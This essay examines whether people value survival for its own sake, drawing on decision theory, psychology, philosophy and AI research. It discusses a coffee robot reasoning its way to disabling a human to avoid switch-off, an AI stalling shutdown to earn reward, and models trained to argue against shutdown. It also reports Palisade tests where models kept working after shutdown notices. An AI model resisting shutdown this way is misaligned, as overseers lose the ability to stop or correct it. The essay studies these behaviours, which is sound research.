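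A driver who has often got home safely while drunk may make the same mistake, but he can also read about other people's crashes. AIXI doesn't have to conclude that it is immortal either. If it always stays away from a cliff, it gets no evidence that jumping would be safe, so it can go on believing that the fall would kill it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the missing probability represents death, because they know of no strong argument that it does. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor model of the world, and the agent may live on after the program fails. They propose treating the missing probability as complete ignorance of what comes next, and examine an agent that responds by assuming the worst.

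In one of their examples, the agent's best choice depends on whether the end of the interaction means death or only that the agent doesn't know what comes next. A safe action earns 1 point per step. A risky action earns 2 points, but each time the agent takes it there is a 50 per cent chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. A reward at the first step counts for half its value, at the second for a quarter, and so on. If the end is death, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3 and always choosing the safe one is worth 1, so the agent plays safe. If the agent doesn't know what comes next, the worst it can expect after the interaction ends is 1 point per step. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take the risk.

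The two interpretations agree when the lowest possible reward is zero. They differ when rewards are negative, because an agent that assumes the worst would expect continued punishment after the gap and have no reason to seek it. The theorem about agents that seek death therefore depends on the gap being death. For people, death certainly ends the experiences of this life, though many expect another life to follow.

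### Fetching the coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a simpler example in a 2019 argument on Facebook with Yann LeCun, who led the company's AI research. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces their exchange. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Someone might switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot can press a button that disables that person. He argued that, however small the chance of being switched off, the best plan for fetching the coffee must include pressing the button, even though the robot has no emotions or survival instinct.

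Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the person will switch it off first. If it ignores the danger, its expected reward is 0.9. If it prevents the switch-off, its expected reward is 1. It should therefore be willing to give up to 0.1 of reward to stay on. It would press the button if doing so reduced its reward by 0.05, but not if it reduced it by 0.2.

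The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. The same calculation can include that risk. If people stop the robot one time in five when it reaches for the button, its chance of delivering the coffee falls to 80 per cent, so it does better leaving the button alone. Russell replied that he had claimed only that pressing the button was the best solution to the problem as he had defined it.

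LeCun pointed out that staying on is worth nothing to the robot once it has delivered the coffee. But suppose it has to deliver a cup every morning for as long as it runs, with the same 10 per cent risk of being switched off between deliveries and a discount factor of 0.9. It is then in the same position as the first agent in this section, and permanent protection from being switched off is worth 4.7 cups of coffee. The novelist who wants to live only until the book is finished resembles the robot with a single delivery, but most people are more like the one with daily deliveries, because looking after children or seeing friends has no obvious end.

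### Empowerment

The coffee robot wants to stay on because of one particular task. Cannell's explanation of why people avoid death relies on something more general, a drive to keep options open. Christoph Salge and two colleagues illustrate it with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open. The formal measure of such options is *empowerment*. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives a standard definition, which in slightly simpler notation is:

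Empowerment of state *s* = max over *p*(*A*) of *I*(*A*; *S′* | *s*)

Here *A* is the agent's action and *S′* is what its sensors register afterwards. *I* is the mutual information between them, the number of bits by which seeing *S′* reduces an observer's uncertainty about which action the agent took. The definition uses the probabilities of the agent's actions, *p*(*A*), that make this number as large as possible.

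Suppose an agent stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. If it is equally likely to choose any door, an observer needs log₂ 4, or 2, bits of information to know which one it chose. Seeing which room the agent is in supplies both bits, so the agent's empowerment is 2 bits. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) notes that empowerment is highest when every action has a distinct result, so 2 bits is the most an agent with four actions can have. If two of the doors led to the same room, its empowerment would fall to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A dead agent has the same future whatever it might have done, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

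Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what happens, not how many things might happen. A storm could carry a swimmer to any of a hundred beaches, but if her strokes don't affect where she lands, her empowerment is zero.

In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) equate zero empowerment with death and conclude that a creature maximising empowerment would have "a natural drive for death aversion". They hypothesise that evolution produced creatures that behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal, whether or not any creature calculates it, but they do not consider the evidence conclusive.

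Cannell goes further in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He thinks that empowerment drives most human learning and that curiosity and the desire for status grow out of it. Babies begin by discovering which movements they can control. As their world models improve, they can imagine more distant futures and judge how much they could do in each. When they learn what death is, their world model predicts a future in which they can do nothing. No future could score lower, so they fear death as soon as they understand it, without being taught to.

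This would also avoid the problem of locating the concept of death in the brain. The inherited drive would only need to estimate how many options remain in the future a person is imagining. But it's not obvious that a genetically specified circuit could read those options out of a learned world model more easily than it could recognise death. Cannell's best answer is probably that the drive is part of how the whole learning system works, as prediction errors are, and so doesn't depend on locating particular cells.

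His description of the result as a "learned instrumental goal" is harder to defend. If people inherit a drive to have options, they want options for their own sake. Someone who avoids death because it would leave them with no options is protecting something they already value, and may have no further goal in mind. Avoiding death is then a means only in the loose sense that people must be alive to have any options.

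Slaughter and Griffiths found that children who understood death better were less afraid of it. This doesn't fit Cannell's account well, because he would expect children to start fearing death as they come to understand it. He could reply that these children disliked the idea of death without being frightened by it, or that four-year-olds are still poor at imagining distant futures.

### Byrnes's reply

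Byrnes thinks neither babies nor adults have an innate drive for empowerment as such, because they could not calculate it. Even a machine with only four possible actions at each step would have to consider 4¹⁰, or more than a million, sequences of actions to look ten steps ahead, so engineers normally use approximations. Cannell says that artificial agents driven by such approximations have learned to escape predators and open doors, but he concedes that many of them operated in simple worlds whose rules they were given in advance.

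Byrnes proposes in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* that people inherit many specific drives which together make them act roughly as if they wanted empowerment. A quick temper can give a person more influence because others learn not to cross them, but that isn't why they lose their temper. People also learn to seek empowerment because it is useful. Byrnes likes having money, for example, because he has used it to get other things he likes. In his earlier exchange with Cannell, he argued that curiosity and the ability to plan were enough for people to learn this. A curious child learns how the world works, and a child who can plan will notice that having more options helps with almost anything.

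Cannell answered that babies do learn from a general signal of this kind, since they come to control their limbs without being taught. In his view, the same signal later leads them to try to influence their parents, and eventually to seek status. Byrnes thinks the desire for status has its own innate basis.

Cannell's and Byrnes's accounts make different predictions about a person with no plans. If Cannell is right, that person should still hate the thought of losing every option. If curiosity and planning are enough to explain the aversion to death, as in Byrnes's account, it should weaken along with the person's plans, unless something else sustains it. Byrnes's account is simpler, because everyone agrees that people are curious and can plan. However, Byrnes learned the benefits of money by living with and without it, and nobody can learn the benefits of staying alive that way. People have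 to work them out or hear about them from others.

*The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) reverses Cannell's explanation. It begins with agents that drift towards death unless they spend energy to prevent it, and argues that they would acquire a drive to keep themselves intact. Empowerment is then useful because an agent with more options is more likely to meet its future needs. On this view, people want options in order to stay alive. Either explanation could account for a rich person who keeps adding to their savings.

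### When the future looks bad

If staying alive is a means, people's wish to live should depend on what they expect from life. Harvey Chochinov and colleagues (1999) asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day. On average, a patient's largest change within 12 hours was about a third of the scale. Depression, anxiety, breathlessness and general wellbeing were the best predictors of will to live. A patient who feels wretched presumably expects less from the coming days, which fits the idea of life as a means. But breathlessness also triggers an innate alarm response, which may affect the will to live more directly.

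People who have considered suicide can often say what kept them alive. Marsha Linehan and colleagues (1983) collected such reasons and turned them into a questionnaire. Many concerned children and other family members, or a belief that things could improve. Others were moral objections, worry about what people would think, and fear of the act itself. In most of these reasons, life is valuable as a means to something else. But people may not know their own motives well, and may find it easier to name a family member than a drive to avoid death.

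Ping Qin and Preben Bo Mortensen (2003) found in Danish population records that parents, especially mothers of very young children, were less likely than other people to die by suicide. We would expect this if caring for others is a reason to live. But people already in good health may be more likely to become parents, so having children may not explain the whole difference.

Expectations about the future also matter. Aaron Beck and colleagues (1985) followed 207 patients hospitalized with suicidal thoughts. Hopelessness predicted suicide over the next five to ten years better than the overall severity of depression did, though most patients with high hopelessness scores did not die by suicide.

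Hopelessness is a poor guide to what will happen, because being unable to think of good things ahead does not make them less likely. Andrew MacLeod and colleagues (1997) asked people who had recently harmed themselves what they were looking forward to and what they were dreading. They thought of fewer good things than the comparison group but no more bad ones.

Nobody should apply the theorem about negative rewards to a person in crisis. The agent in the theorem knows exactly what its future holds and is right that it will never improve, but a person in crisis knows neither. Consider an agent that will get −1 for five steps and +1 at every step after that, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no risk of dying. Its life is worth about +1.8 even at the start of the bad period. If it wrongly predicts that the bad period will never end, it will put the value at −10, even though its reward function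 and planning are the same.

Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. David Owens and colleagues (2002) reviewed 90 studies of people treated in hospital after harming themselves. Between 0.5 and 2 per cent had died by suicide after a year, and somewhat more than 5 per cent after nine years or longer. Suicidal crises often pass, and treatment and support can help people through them. Anyone having such thoughts can talk to a doctor, a crisis line or someone they trust.

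### Pain, foresight and what holds people back

The psychologist C. A. Soper argued in *The Evolution of Suicide* (2018) that suicide is a side effect of two useful traits. Pain, including emotional pain, makes any animal want to escape. Foresight lets people find ways to escape that other animals can't imagine, and understand that death would end the pain. Suicide is very rare among young children, who cannot yet think this way, as Soper's argument would lead us to expect. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey took a similar view in *The Lure of Death* (2018). Unlike the terror management theorists, he worries that some of our ancestors who were suffering might have seen death as a relief.

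Soper's theory supports the idea that planning can work against survival as well as for it, but it also raises a problem for the view that life is only a means. Far more people go through long periods of severe pain or despair than attempt suicide. If only a calculation about the future kept them alive, many more of them should attempt it. Soper thinks evolution must have produced protections against suicide. He counts some common mental disorders among them, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that people with those disorders have a higher risk of suicide. Much of the protection could also come from ordinary sources, such as hope that things will change or reluctance to hurt a parent.

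The psychologist Thomas Joiner offered another explanation in *Why People Die by Suicide* (2005). He thinks people come to want to die when they feel both that they don't belong and that they are a burden to others. The sense of being a burden is often badly mistaken. But wanting to die is not enough to lead to a suicide attempt, because people also have a strong fear of pain and death. Repeated painful or frightening experiences can reduce this fear, and Joiner calls the result *acquired capability*. Carol Chu and colleagues (2017) combined a decade of studies of the theory and found that the factors it names were modestly related to suicidal thoughts and attempts.

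If Joiner is right, something holds people back from suicide even when they no longer expect anything good from life. If staying alive were only a means to other goals, that restraint would disappear, just as the coffee robot would stop resisting shutdown once the coffee is on the table. However, his theory doesn't settle where the fear comes from. It could come entirely from built-in alarms about pain and injury, or from the association between harm and death that Byrnes's model would produce. Experience can weaken the fear, which is consistent with both explanations and also with an inherited fear of death.

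People with locked-in syndrome test Cannell's theory in particular. They are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many communicate only by moving their eyes. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) received usable answers about wellbeing from 65 patients, through their carers. Forty-seven described themselves as happy. Only 7 per cent of respondents wanted euthanasia, though more than half said they would not want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped. Their empowerment must be far lower than before, though not zero, since an eye movement can bring a nurse or a grandchild into the room. The happier patients may have been more willing to take part. Still, losing many options evidently doesn't have to make life seem nearly as bad as death.

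### Dying for someone else

An agent that cared only about its own empowerment would never give up its life for anyone or want to die to escape pain, because death is the lowest score it could get. Cannell accepts that empowerment cannot be the only motive and adds sexual attraction and altruism. In a discussion of whether AI systems should try to empower people, Zhao similarly objected that more empowerment can conflict with what a person wants, including whether they want to live or die.

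Self-sacrifice is also a problem for a simple reward-maximiser. Suppose a father could try to save his daughter from a fire, but would have a 60 per cent chance of dying. His remaining life is worth 10 to him and her survival is worth 20. She has a 10 per cent chance of surviving if he stays outside and a 90 per cent chance if he goes in.

If he cares about her survival whether or not he lives to see it, staying outside is worth 10 + 2 = 12 and going in is worth 4 + 18 = 22, so he goes in. If he values her survival only for the pleasure it will give him, he must survive to feel that pleasure. Going in is then worth 0.4 × (10 + 18) = 11.2, assuming that his chance of surviving does not depend on hers. This is less than 12, so he stays outside. Expecting grief or guilt might still persuade him to go in, but he would then be seeking his own relief.

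Parents who would go in therefore seem to have goals for the world after their death, not only for their own future experience. Wyeth and Hutter's more general version of AIXI can have such goals because it can assign a value to a whole history, including one that ends early. It could rank a short life in which the daughter survives above a long one in which she doesn't. A father with this ranking treats survival as a means, and gives it up when it conflicts with something he wants more.

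Real rescuers may act without weighing the risk. David Rand and Ziv Epstein (2014) collected published statements by 51 people who had received the Carnegie Hero Medal for risking their lives to save others. Readers of the statements judged that most of them had acted on impulse. However, the medal-winners may have remembered a quick decision as no decision, and the study left out people who hesitated until it was too late, because they received no medals. If most rescuers do act on impulse, a rescue may be weak evidence of how much the rescuer values survival, because the rescuer did not weigh it. The impulse to protect one's own child may well have an innate basis, since it helps pass on the parent's genes.

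Some sacrifices are deliberate. In 1941 Maximilian Kolbe, a Franciscan priest imprisoned at Auschwitz, volunteered to die in place of Franciszek Gajowniczek, a stranger who had cried out for his wife and children. Gajowniczek lived until 1995. Kolbe had time to think, and he wasn't protecting a relative. But he believed in a life after death, so he may not have thought he was giving up everything.

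Someone who deliberately sacrifices their life may still have had to overcome an inherited fear of death. Pain is certainly innate, and parents still burn their hands pulling children away from fires.

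## When a means becomes an end in itself

People often keep wanting something after it has stopped being useful to them. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) gave the example of a sailor who went to sea to earn a living and still craves the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. A miser who learned thrift when he was poor may likewise keep hoarding when he is rich. Allport called this *functional autonomy*, meaning that one motive grows out of another and then stops depending on it.

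People could likewise come to value staying alive first as a means and later for itself. Byrnes and Cannell debated whether the wish to live is innate or a learned instrumental goal, which largely excluded this possibility.

Allport's evidence was that the motive outlasts its purpose, but it is hard to be sure of this in his examples. The sailor may have enjoyed the wind and the company from his first voyage, in which case he always had a second reason for going. In another example, a mother looks after an unwanted baby because she fears what the neighbours will say. She comes to love the child and stands by him even when he grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings. Allport thought practice had turned a duty into love, but she may have had an inherited tendency to become attached to her baby that was slow to take effect. The miser, too, might be saving because he is still afraid of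 being poor.

William McDougall, who traced all human motives to a few instincts, had already raised a different objection. If people come to love whatever they do often enough, everyone should love getting dressed. Allport accepted this and amended the theory. He argued that a small child learning to walk does it for its own sake, but that walking becomes only a means once she can do it without thinking. Science and love hold people's interest for decades because people never finish with them.

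The amended theory's implications for survival are unclear. People never finish the task of staying alive, so the motive to survive should last. But most of what they do to stay alive, such as looking both ways before crossing a road, is as automatic as buttoning a shirt.

### Habits and plans

Allport said little about how a means could turn into an end. Reinforcement learning offers an explanation, because a learner can judge an action in two ways. It can plan, working out what the action leads to and what that outcome is worth now. Or it can store a single number for the action, raise it whenever reward follows, and use that number later without tracing where it came from.

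Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever produces a sugar pellet worth 1 point. Both methods now value a press at about 1. Then the rat eats some pellets away from the lever and gets sick, so a pellet is now worth −1. A rat that plans will stop pressing because it knows the lever produces pellets, but a rat that relies on the stored number will keep pressing because nothing has happened at the lever to change that number. Psychologists call this a *devaluation test*. They withhold the pellets during the test, because a rat that pressed and got a disgusting pellet would soon correct its stored number.

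Christopher Adams ran such a test in 1982. Some of his rats had earned 100 pellets by pressing the lever, and others had earned 500. After he made the pellets sickening, the rats with less practice pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets. The rats with more practice pressed about as much as before.

Allport cited a similar finding from 1917, that rats which had learned a task when hungry often kept performing it after they had eaten their fill. There may be a more ordinary explanation. Bernard Balleine found in 1992 that rats trained when hungry worked just as hard when full, unless they had previously eaten the same food when full. Apparently they had to discover that the food was less enjoyable then. A rat can therefore plan and still persist, because its estimate of the outcome's value is out of date.

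The evidence from people is mixed. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had volunteers press buttons for snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Those who had practiced for three days kept pressing for that snack, while those who had practiced for one day pressed less for it. But Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce habits in people through extra practice and failed each time.

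Habit alone doesn't explain how people find new ways to pursue a goal. Adams's well-practised rats pressed a lever in front of them, but a miser thinks up new ways to get money, and people who want to live think up new ways to survive. Buying a first carbon monoxide detector, for example, can't be a habit, because the buyer has never done it before. So if survival is a learned end, its stored value must somehow enter into planning.

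A means could become an end in itself because planning has to stop somewhere. A chess program can't follow every line of play to checkmate, so it looks some moves ahead and then scores the position by rules of thumb, such as who has more pieces. It gives value to capturing a rook even if it never calculates how the capture will help it win. Similarly, a person deciding whether to have an operation can't list everything she would do with another thirty years, so her planning may stop at "I survive" and use whatever value she has come to attach to survival.

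A stored value of this kind would persist for a while after the reasons for it were gone. If an agent runs no risk of dying, discounts later reward by 0.9 per day and earns 1 point a day, its life is worth 10 points. Suppose its rewards then drop permanently to zero. An agent that knows about the change and calculates the value of its life from all future rewards will immediately value it at 0. One that corrects its stored value by a tenth of the error each day will still value its life at about 5 after 69 days. The stored value eventually fades because the agent experiences the lack of reward every day.

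### The dogs that kept jumping

A learner that avoids something has no such daily correction. In the early 1950s Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne trained dogs in a box divided in two by a barrier. The light above the dog went out and a gate over the barrier opened. Ten seconds later the floor on the dog's side gave it a very strong electric shock that lasted until it jumped to the other side. After only a few shocks, most dogs began to jump as soon as the light went out.

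The researchers then turned the shocks off for good. The dogs typically kept jumping until testing ended, after 200 trials at ten a day, and many jumped faster as time went on. Blocking the jump with a sheet of glass, so that the dogs had to stay and find out that nothing happened, cured only a few of them. Shocking them on the side they jumped to also cured only a few, and some jumped faster into the shock. Using both methods together worked on most of the dogs.

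Successful avoidance keeps a dog from learning that the shocks have stopped. Suppose jumping has a value of −1 because of the effort it takes, and the early shocks have given staying put a stored value of −10. Each time the dog stays and nothing happens, the stored value moves a quarter of the way towards zero. After nine such trials it would be about −0.75, and staying would be the better choice. But the stored value changes only when the dog stays. If the dog is slow to jump on one trial in fifty, it will need about 450 trials, and if it always jumps, it will never learn that staying is safe.

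Psychologists disagree about why the dogs kept jumping. Orval Hobart Mowrer theorized that pain had made the warning signal frightening, and that the relief of escaping the signal rewarded the jump. However, every trial without a shock should have made the signal a little less frightening, and the dogs did look increasingly calm, yet they kept jumping. Solomon and Wynne suggested that a quick jump ended each trial before the fear had time to develop, which protected it from being unlearned. Martin Seligman and James Johnston argued in 1973 that the dogs expected a shock if they stayed and no shock if they jumped. Each jump went as the dogs expected, so they kept jumping and never tested whether staying would still bring a shock.

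If Seligman and Johnston were right, these dogs are a poor example of functional autonomy, because they were still jumping to avoid a shock, not knowing that it would no longer come. Persistence is evidence that a behaviour has become an end in itself only if the animal or person knows that it no longer achieves anything, as the rich miser does. The dogs had also received unusually strong shocks. In many later experiments, mostly on rats and with milder shocks, avoidance died out much sooner.

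### An outcome nobody can sample

Death is the extreme case of something avoided. A dog that avoids a floor could hesitate one day and learn that the floor is safe. But if childhood accidents and frightened relatives make someone averse to the idea of dying, no later experience of death can weaken that aversion.

Experience can still weaken fears of particular dangers. A nervous flier who takes forty flights may become less afraid as she learns that flying rarely kills people, but this gives her no reason to mind a fatal crash any less.

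Frequently thinking about death does not guarantee a correction either. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes discusses people who remain terrified of spiders after thousands of encounters with harmless ones. In his model, expecting the bodily alarm can be enough to trigger it. Someone who sees a garden spider and expects to be alarmed then feels alarmed, which seems to confirm that the alarm was warranted. The thought of dying might stay frightening in the same way. Exposure therapy sometimes breaks this cycle, but without treatment such fears may last a lifetime.

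An aversion to dying and a liking for being alive should therefore behave differently, even if a person learned both. The liking should slowly change with the quality of the person's life, because each day provides evidence about it, but the aversion could stay the same. This makes persistence weaker evidence that the fear of death is innate, since a fear learned at age six could be just as persistent.

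### Keys and chests

Artificial agents can also come to pursue a means for its own sake, and in their case researchers know exactly what the reward was. In the best-known example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained small neural networks to play simple video games (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). In one game, the agent moves through a maze containing keys and locked chests. It gets a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up one key, but no reward for picking up keys.

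The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested the agent, without further training, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where at least half the keys were useless. The agent usually made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although the delay gained it nothing. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

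Nothing in training had discouraged this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game and compares two possible goals, one that counts only chests and one that also counts keys. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to nearly the same behaviour, though an agent whose goal includes keys picks them up slightly too early. With 10 keys and 3 chests, that agent makes long detours for keys.

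Most human lives are like the mazes with few keys. Someone who wants to live for its own sake and someone who wants to live for the sake of their family will both wear a seat belt and see a doctor about a lump. As long as the two motives lead to the same actions, a learner is given little reason by experience to acquire one rather than the other.

A few exceptions may be enough to change what an agent learns. In another of their games, Langosco and colleagues always put a coin at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agents learned to run right and ignore coins placed elsewhere. The agents did much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. People sometimes face a conflict between staying alive and their other goals, as rescuers do, but few face this often, and those who give up their lives can't learn from it.

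The comparison with people has limits. The key-collecting agent could not learn during the test, so its persistence is less surprising than that of the dogs, which were free to learn and did not. It is also unclear whether the agent wanted keys the way a miser wants money. In the coin game, each agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated how much reward was coming. The second component gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, yet when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The two components had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the agent may have had no single goal.

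### Paying a little for the means

A developer can also mistakenly design a reward that treats a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can ruin an agent's behaviour. Its example has three abstract situations, which can be illustrated with a farmer.

The farmer waits for rain, which comes on average one day in a hundred. When it comes, he spends a day digging and loses 1 point. The next day he brings in a harvest worth 20 points, then waits for rain again. A full cycle takes about 102 days and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 points a day. He could also wait forever and earn nothing. His worst option is to keep digging once he has started, which loses him a point every day.

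Now suppose someone who knows digging leads to harvests gives the farmer 1 point for each day of digging instead of taking 1 away. This is only a twentieth of the reward for a harvest.

| What the farmer does | True points per day | Points per day under the altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for ever | 0 | 0 |
| Digs once, harvests and waits again | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Digs for ever | −1 | 1 |

Under the altered reward, the farmer does best by digging forever. Even 0.2 points for a day's digging, a hundredth of what a harvest is worth, would be enough to produce this result. But if rain came on one day in fifteen, a full cycle would take about 17 days and earn 1.24 points a day under the altered reward, so he would go on harvesting and the mistake would do no harm. The danger arises when the end is rarely available while the means is always available and not worth much in itself.

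Developers can make this mistake because they often infer rewards from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common method assumes that people judge an episode only by what they get during it. If they are also thinking of what comes later, the method will treat the means as rewarding in itself. In an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a reward learned from human judgements climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung.

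Being alive meets the conditions in the farmer's case fairly well. It is available every day, while finishing a novel or bringing up a child takes years. Someone who valued safety even modestly for its own sake might keep turning down journeys and friendships because of the risks, and never do anything that made safety worth having. Some anxious people live rather like this, but most people don't, which suggests that they either place little value on safety for its own sake or don't add up rewards as strictly as the farmer does.

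Marklund and colleagues also describe one way an AI system might come to resist being switched off. Suppose its users want it to shut down, and its learned reward gives it some credit for each step towards shutting down. It could then earn the most credit by taking such steps forever and never finishing. Marklund and colleagues present this as self-preservation treated as an end in itself, but that description seems wrong to me. The system treats approaching shutdown as the end, and it stays on to keep collecting credit. If the credit stopped, it would not resist shutting down.

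### Whether the brain keeps means and ends apart

In all these examples an observer can tell means from ends because the reward is written down. Byrnes doubts that the brain draws the same line, and gives an example from his own life. When he first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to look at Twitter, and the idea appealed to him only because of Twitter. After enough repetitions he found himself reaching for the phone without knowing why. The thought of reaching for it had come before something pleasant so often that it had become attractive in itself.

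He also mentions a survey that asked people whether they cared about there being beautiful things in the world, even deep underground where nobody would ever see them. He was most interested in those who would say they had never thought about it and needed a moment. If people carried a list of their final goals, they could look up the answer instead of having to think about it.

If Byrnes is right, there may be no exact answer to whether a given person's wish to live is terminal or instrumental. Cannell could be right that people first learned to avoid death as a means, but wrong about how the aversion works in an adult. One can instead ask what would change the wish, and how quickly. A plan changes as soon as the person finds out its purpose is gone. A stored value changes over weeks or months of living without the old rewards, and an aversion that experience never tests may not change at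 all. One person's wish to live could contain some of each.

Byrnes still distinguishes innate from learned, since he thinks a fixed set of inherited drives lies behind every preference. He also doesn't think machines have to share the confusion. He can imagine a brain-like AI that records how each preference arose, with one link from an innate drive to Twitter and another from Twitter to the phone, so that engineers could trace the preference back to the drive. He says he doesn't know whether this would work.

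### Williams and Frankfurt

Philosophers have argued about which comes first, the wish to live or the things people live for. In a 1973 essay on the tedium of immortality, Bernard Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. A person has conditional desires, such as for food and a comfortable bed, on the assumption that she will be alive, so they give her no reason to live. *Categorical* desires, such as to finish a symphony or see a daughter grow up, do give her a reason, and Williams thought that they sustain the wish to go on living.

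Williams's main example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at age 42 for 300 years. She has done everything a person of her character could want to do, everything now bores her, and she refuses to take the elixir again. Williams thought that anyone's categorical desires would eventually run out, so living forever would become unbearable.

Harry Frankfurt thought Williams had this backwards. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2006), he argued that people look for worthwhile projects because they are going to go on living and don't want to be bored. Their projects are not usually why they want to live. If someone defends himself against an attacker, we can understand why without knowing his plans. Frankfurt regarded the love of life as part of human nature, and presumably a result of natural selection.

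The two views differ over a person who has lost every project and still wants to live. A hypothetical example is Ruth, a seventy-year-old widow whose shop has closed and whose friends have moved away. She has no plans, but she is not depressed. She jumps out of the way of a bus, but this is little evidence that she wants to live, because an automatic alarm response would make her jump whatever she wanted. Then her doctor finds a treatable tumour, and she books the operation. That takes planning, and Frankfurt can easily explain it.

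Williams could reply that he never said a categorical desire had to be grand. Ruth may want to see the cherry tree flower again or to know who wins the election, and she may also expect to find something new to do. This is plausible for most people in her position, but it makes his view very hard to refute, since almost anyone who wants to live can name something they would like to see.

Another way to test Frankfurt's view is to take away everything except life itself. Suppose the operation would keep Ruth alive for twenty years, but she would never regain consciousness. In "Death" (1970), Thomas Nagel suggested that nearly everyone would be indifferent between dying at once and falling into such a coma. If he is right, very few people want to be alive in the way the agent in the maze seemed to want keys. They want to go on experiencing and doing things. Frankfurt could agree, since he thought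 boredom was bad partly because it threatens to extinguish an active mind. But agreeing would bring him closer to Williams, who thought bare existence gives nobody a reason to live.

Ruth's case does not show that the love of life is innate. Staying alive was useful to her every day for seventy years, so she would have a high stored value for it, which would also lead her to book the operation. If nothing good replaces what she lost, that stored value should slowly decline, whereas an inherited love of life should stay much as it was. This difference would be hard to observe, because most people in Ruth's position do find new friends and interests, and those who don't may become depressed, which weakens the wish to live for other reasons. The lower fear of losing the self among older Hindus and Americans is some evidence of a decline, but they had not lost their projects, and a person can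 become less afraid of death without wanting to live any less.

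## Survival behaviour in language models

Researchers can cancel a language model's task or give it a different one to see whether it still tries to survive, and they can repeat the test a thousand times. The roughly equivalent test for Ruth would be to take away her remaining interests one by one and see whether she still books the operation, which nobody can do. The results from models are harder to interpret, though, because language models learn from human writing. A model that pleads for its life may only be producing the words that usually come next in a story about someone in danger.

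Developers train these models in two main stages. During *pretraining*, a program works through an enormous amount of text and predicts each word, or part of a word, from what came before. When it predicts badly, the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The program can better continue "She saw the gun and begged him not to" if it has learned that people generally don't want to die. It also learns how computers in science fiction behave when someone tries to disconnect them.

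During *post-training*, developers turn this predictor into an assistant by training it first to imitate sample conversations and then with reward. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the model receives reward for answers of the kind people prefer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer and reward the model if it is correct.

Neither training stage normally rewards a model for staying in operation, and a model has no obvious counterpart to pain or suffocation, so survival behaviour is unlikely to come from built-in alarms or a built-in fear of death. A model might still reason that it has to keep running to finish a task, or come to value running for its own sake after many tasks in which staying in operation was useful. It could also copy the behaviour from people and fictional machines, without an inherited drive or any reasoning that survival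 serves a goal.

A language model can learn to argue for its own survival by imitation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to imitate short texts in which an assistant argues against its own shutdown because it would lose its accumulated context and leave work unfinished. The models used similar arguments when tested in 36 new scenarios, each a conversation of up to eight turns. In one conversation that a judge scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued clearly for its survival but did not refuse or deceive anyone.

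*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) mentions a more surprising experiment, in which researchers trained models to claim that they were conscious, and the models also began to express preferences about shutdown, deletion and monitoring. One explanation is that the models learned from texts in which characters who call themselves conscious usually object to deletion. Neither experiment shows that ordinary models get their survival behaviour this way, or that a model that argues for its survival would also act to survive.

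Early research also relied on what models say. Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models questionnaires. According to the summary in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and models with more RLHF training expressed a stronger one for avoiding shutdown. Larger models may just have been better at imitating people. RLHF may have taught models to value survival, or people may have preferred answers from an eager assistant, which would say that it can't help anyone once it is off. To separate these explanations, researchers had to give models a chance to act.

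### A shutdown notice during a maths test

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models would resist being shut down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a later version of the experiment with 13 models. Each model solved a series of maths problems, using a command to request the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

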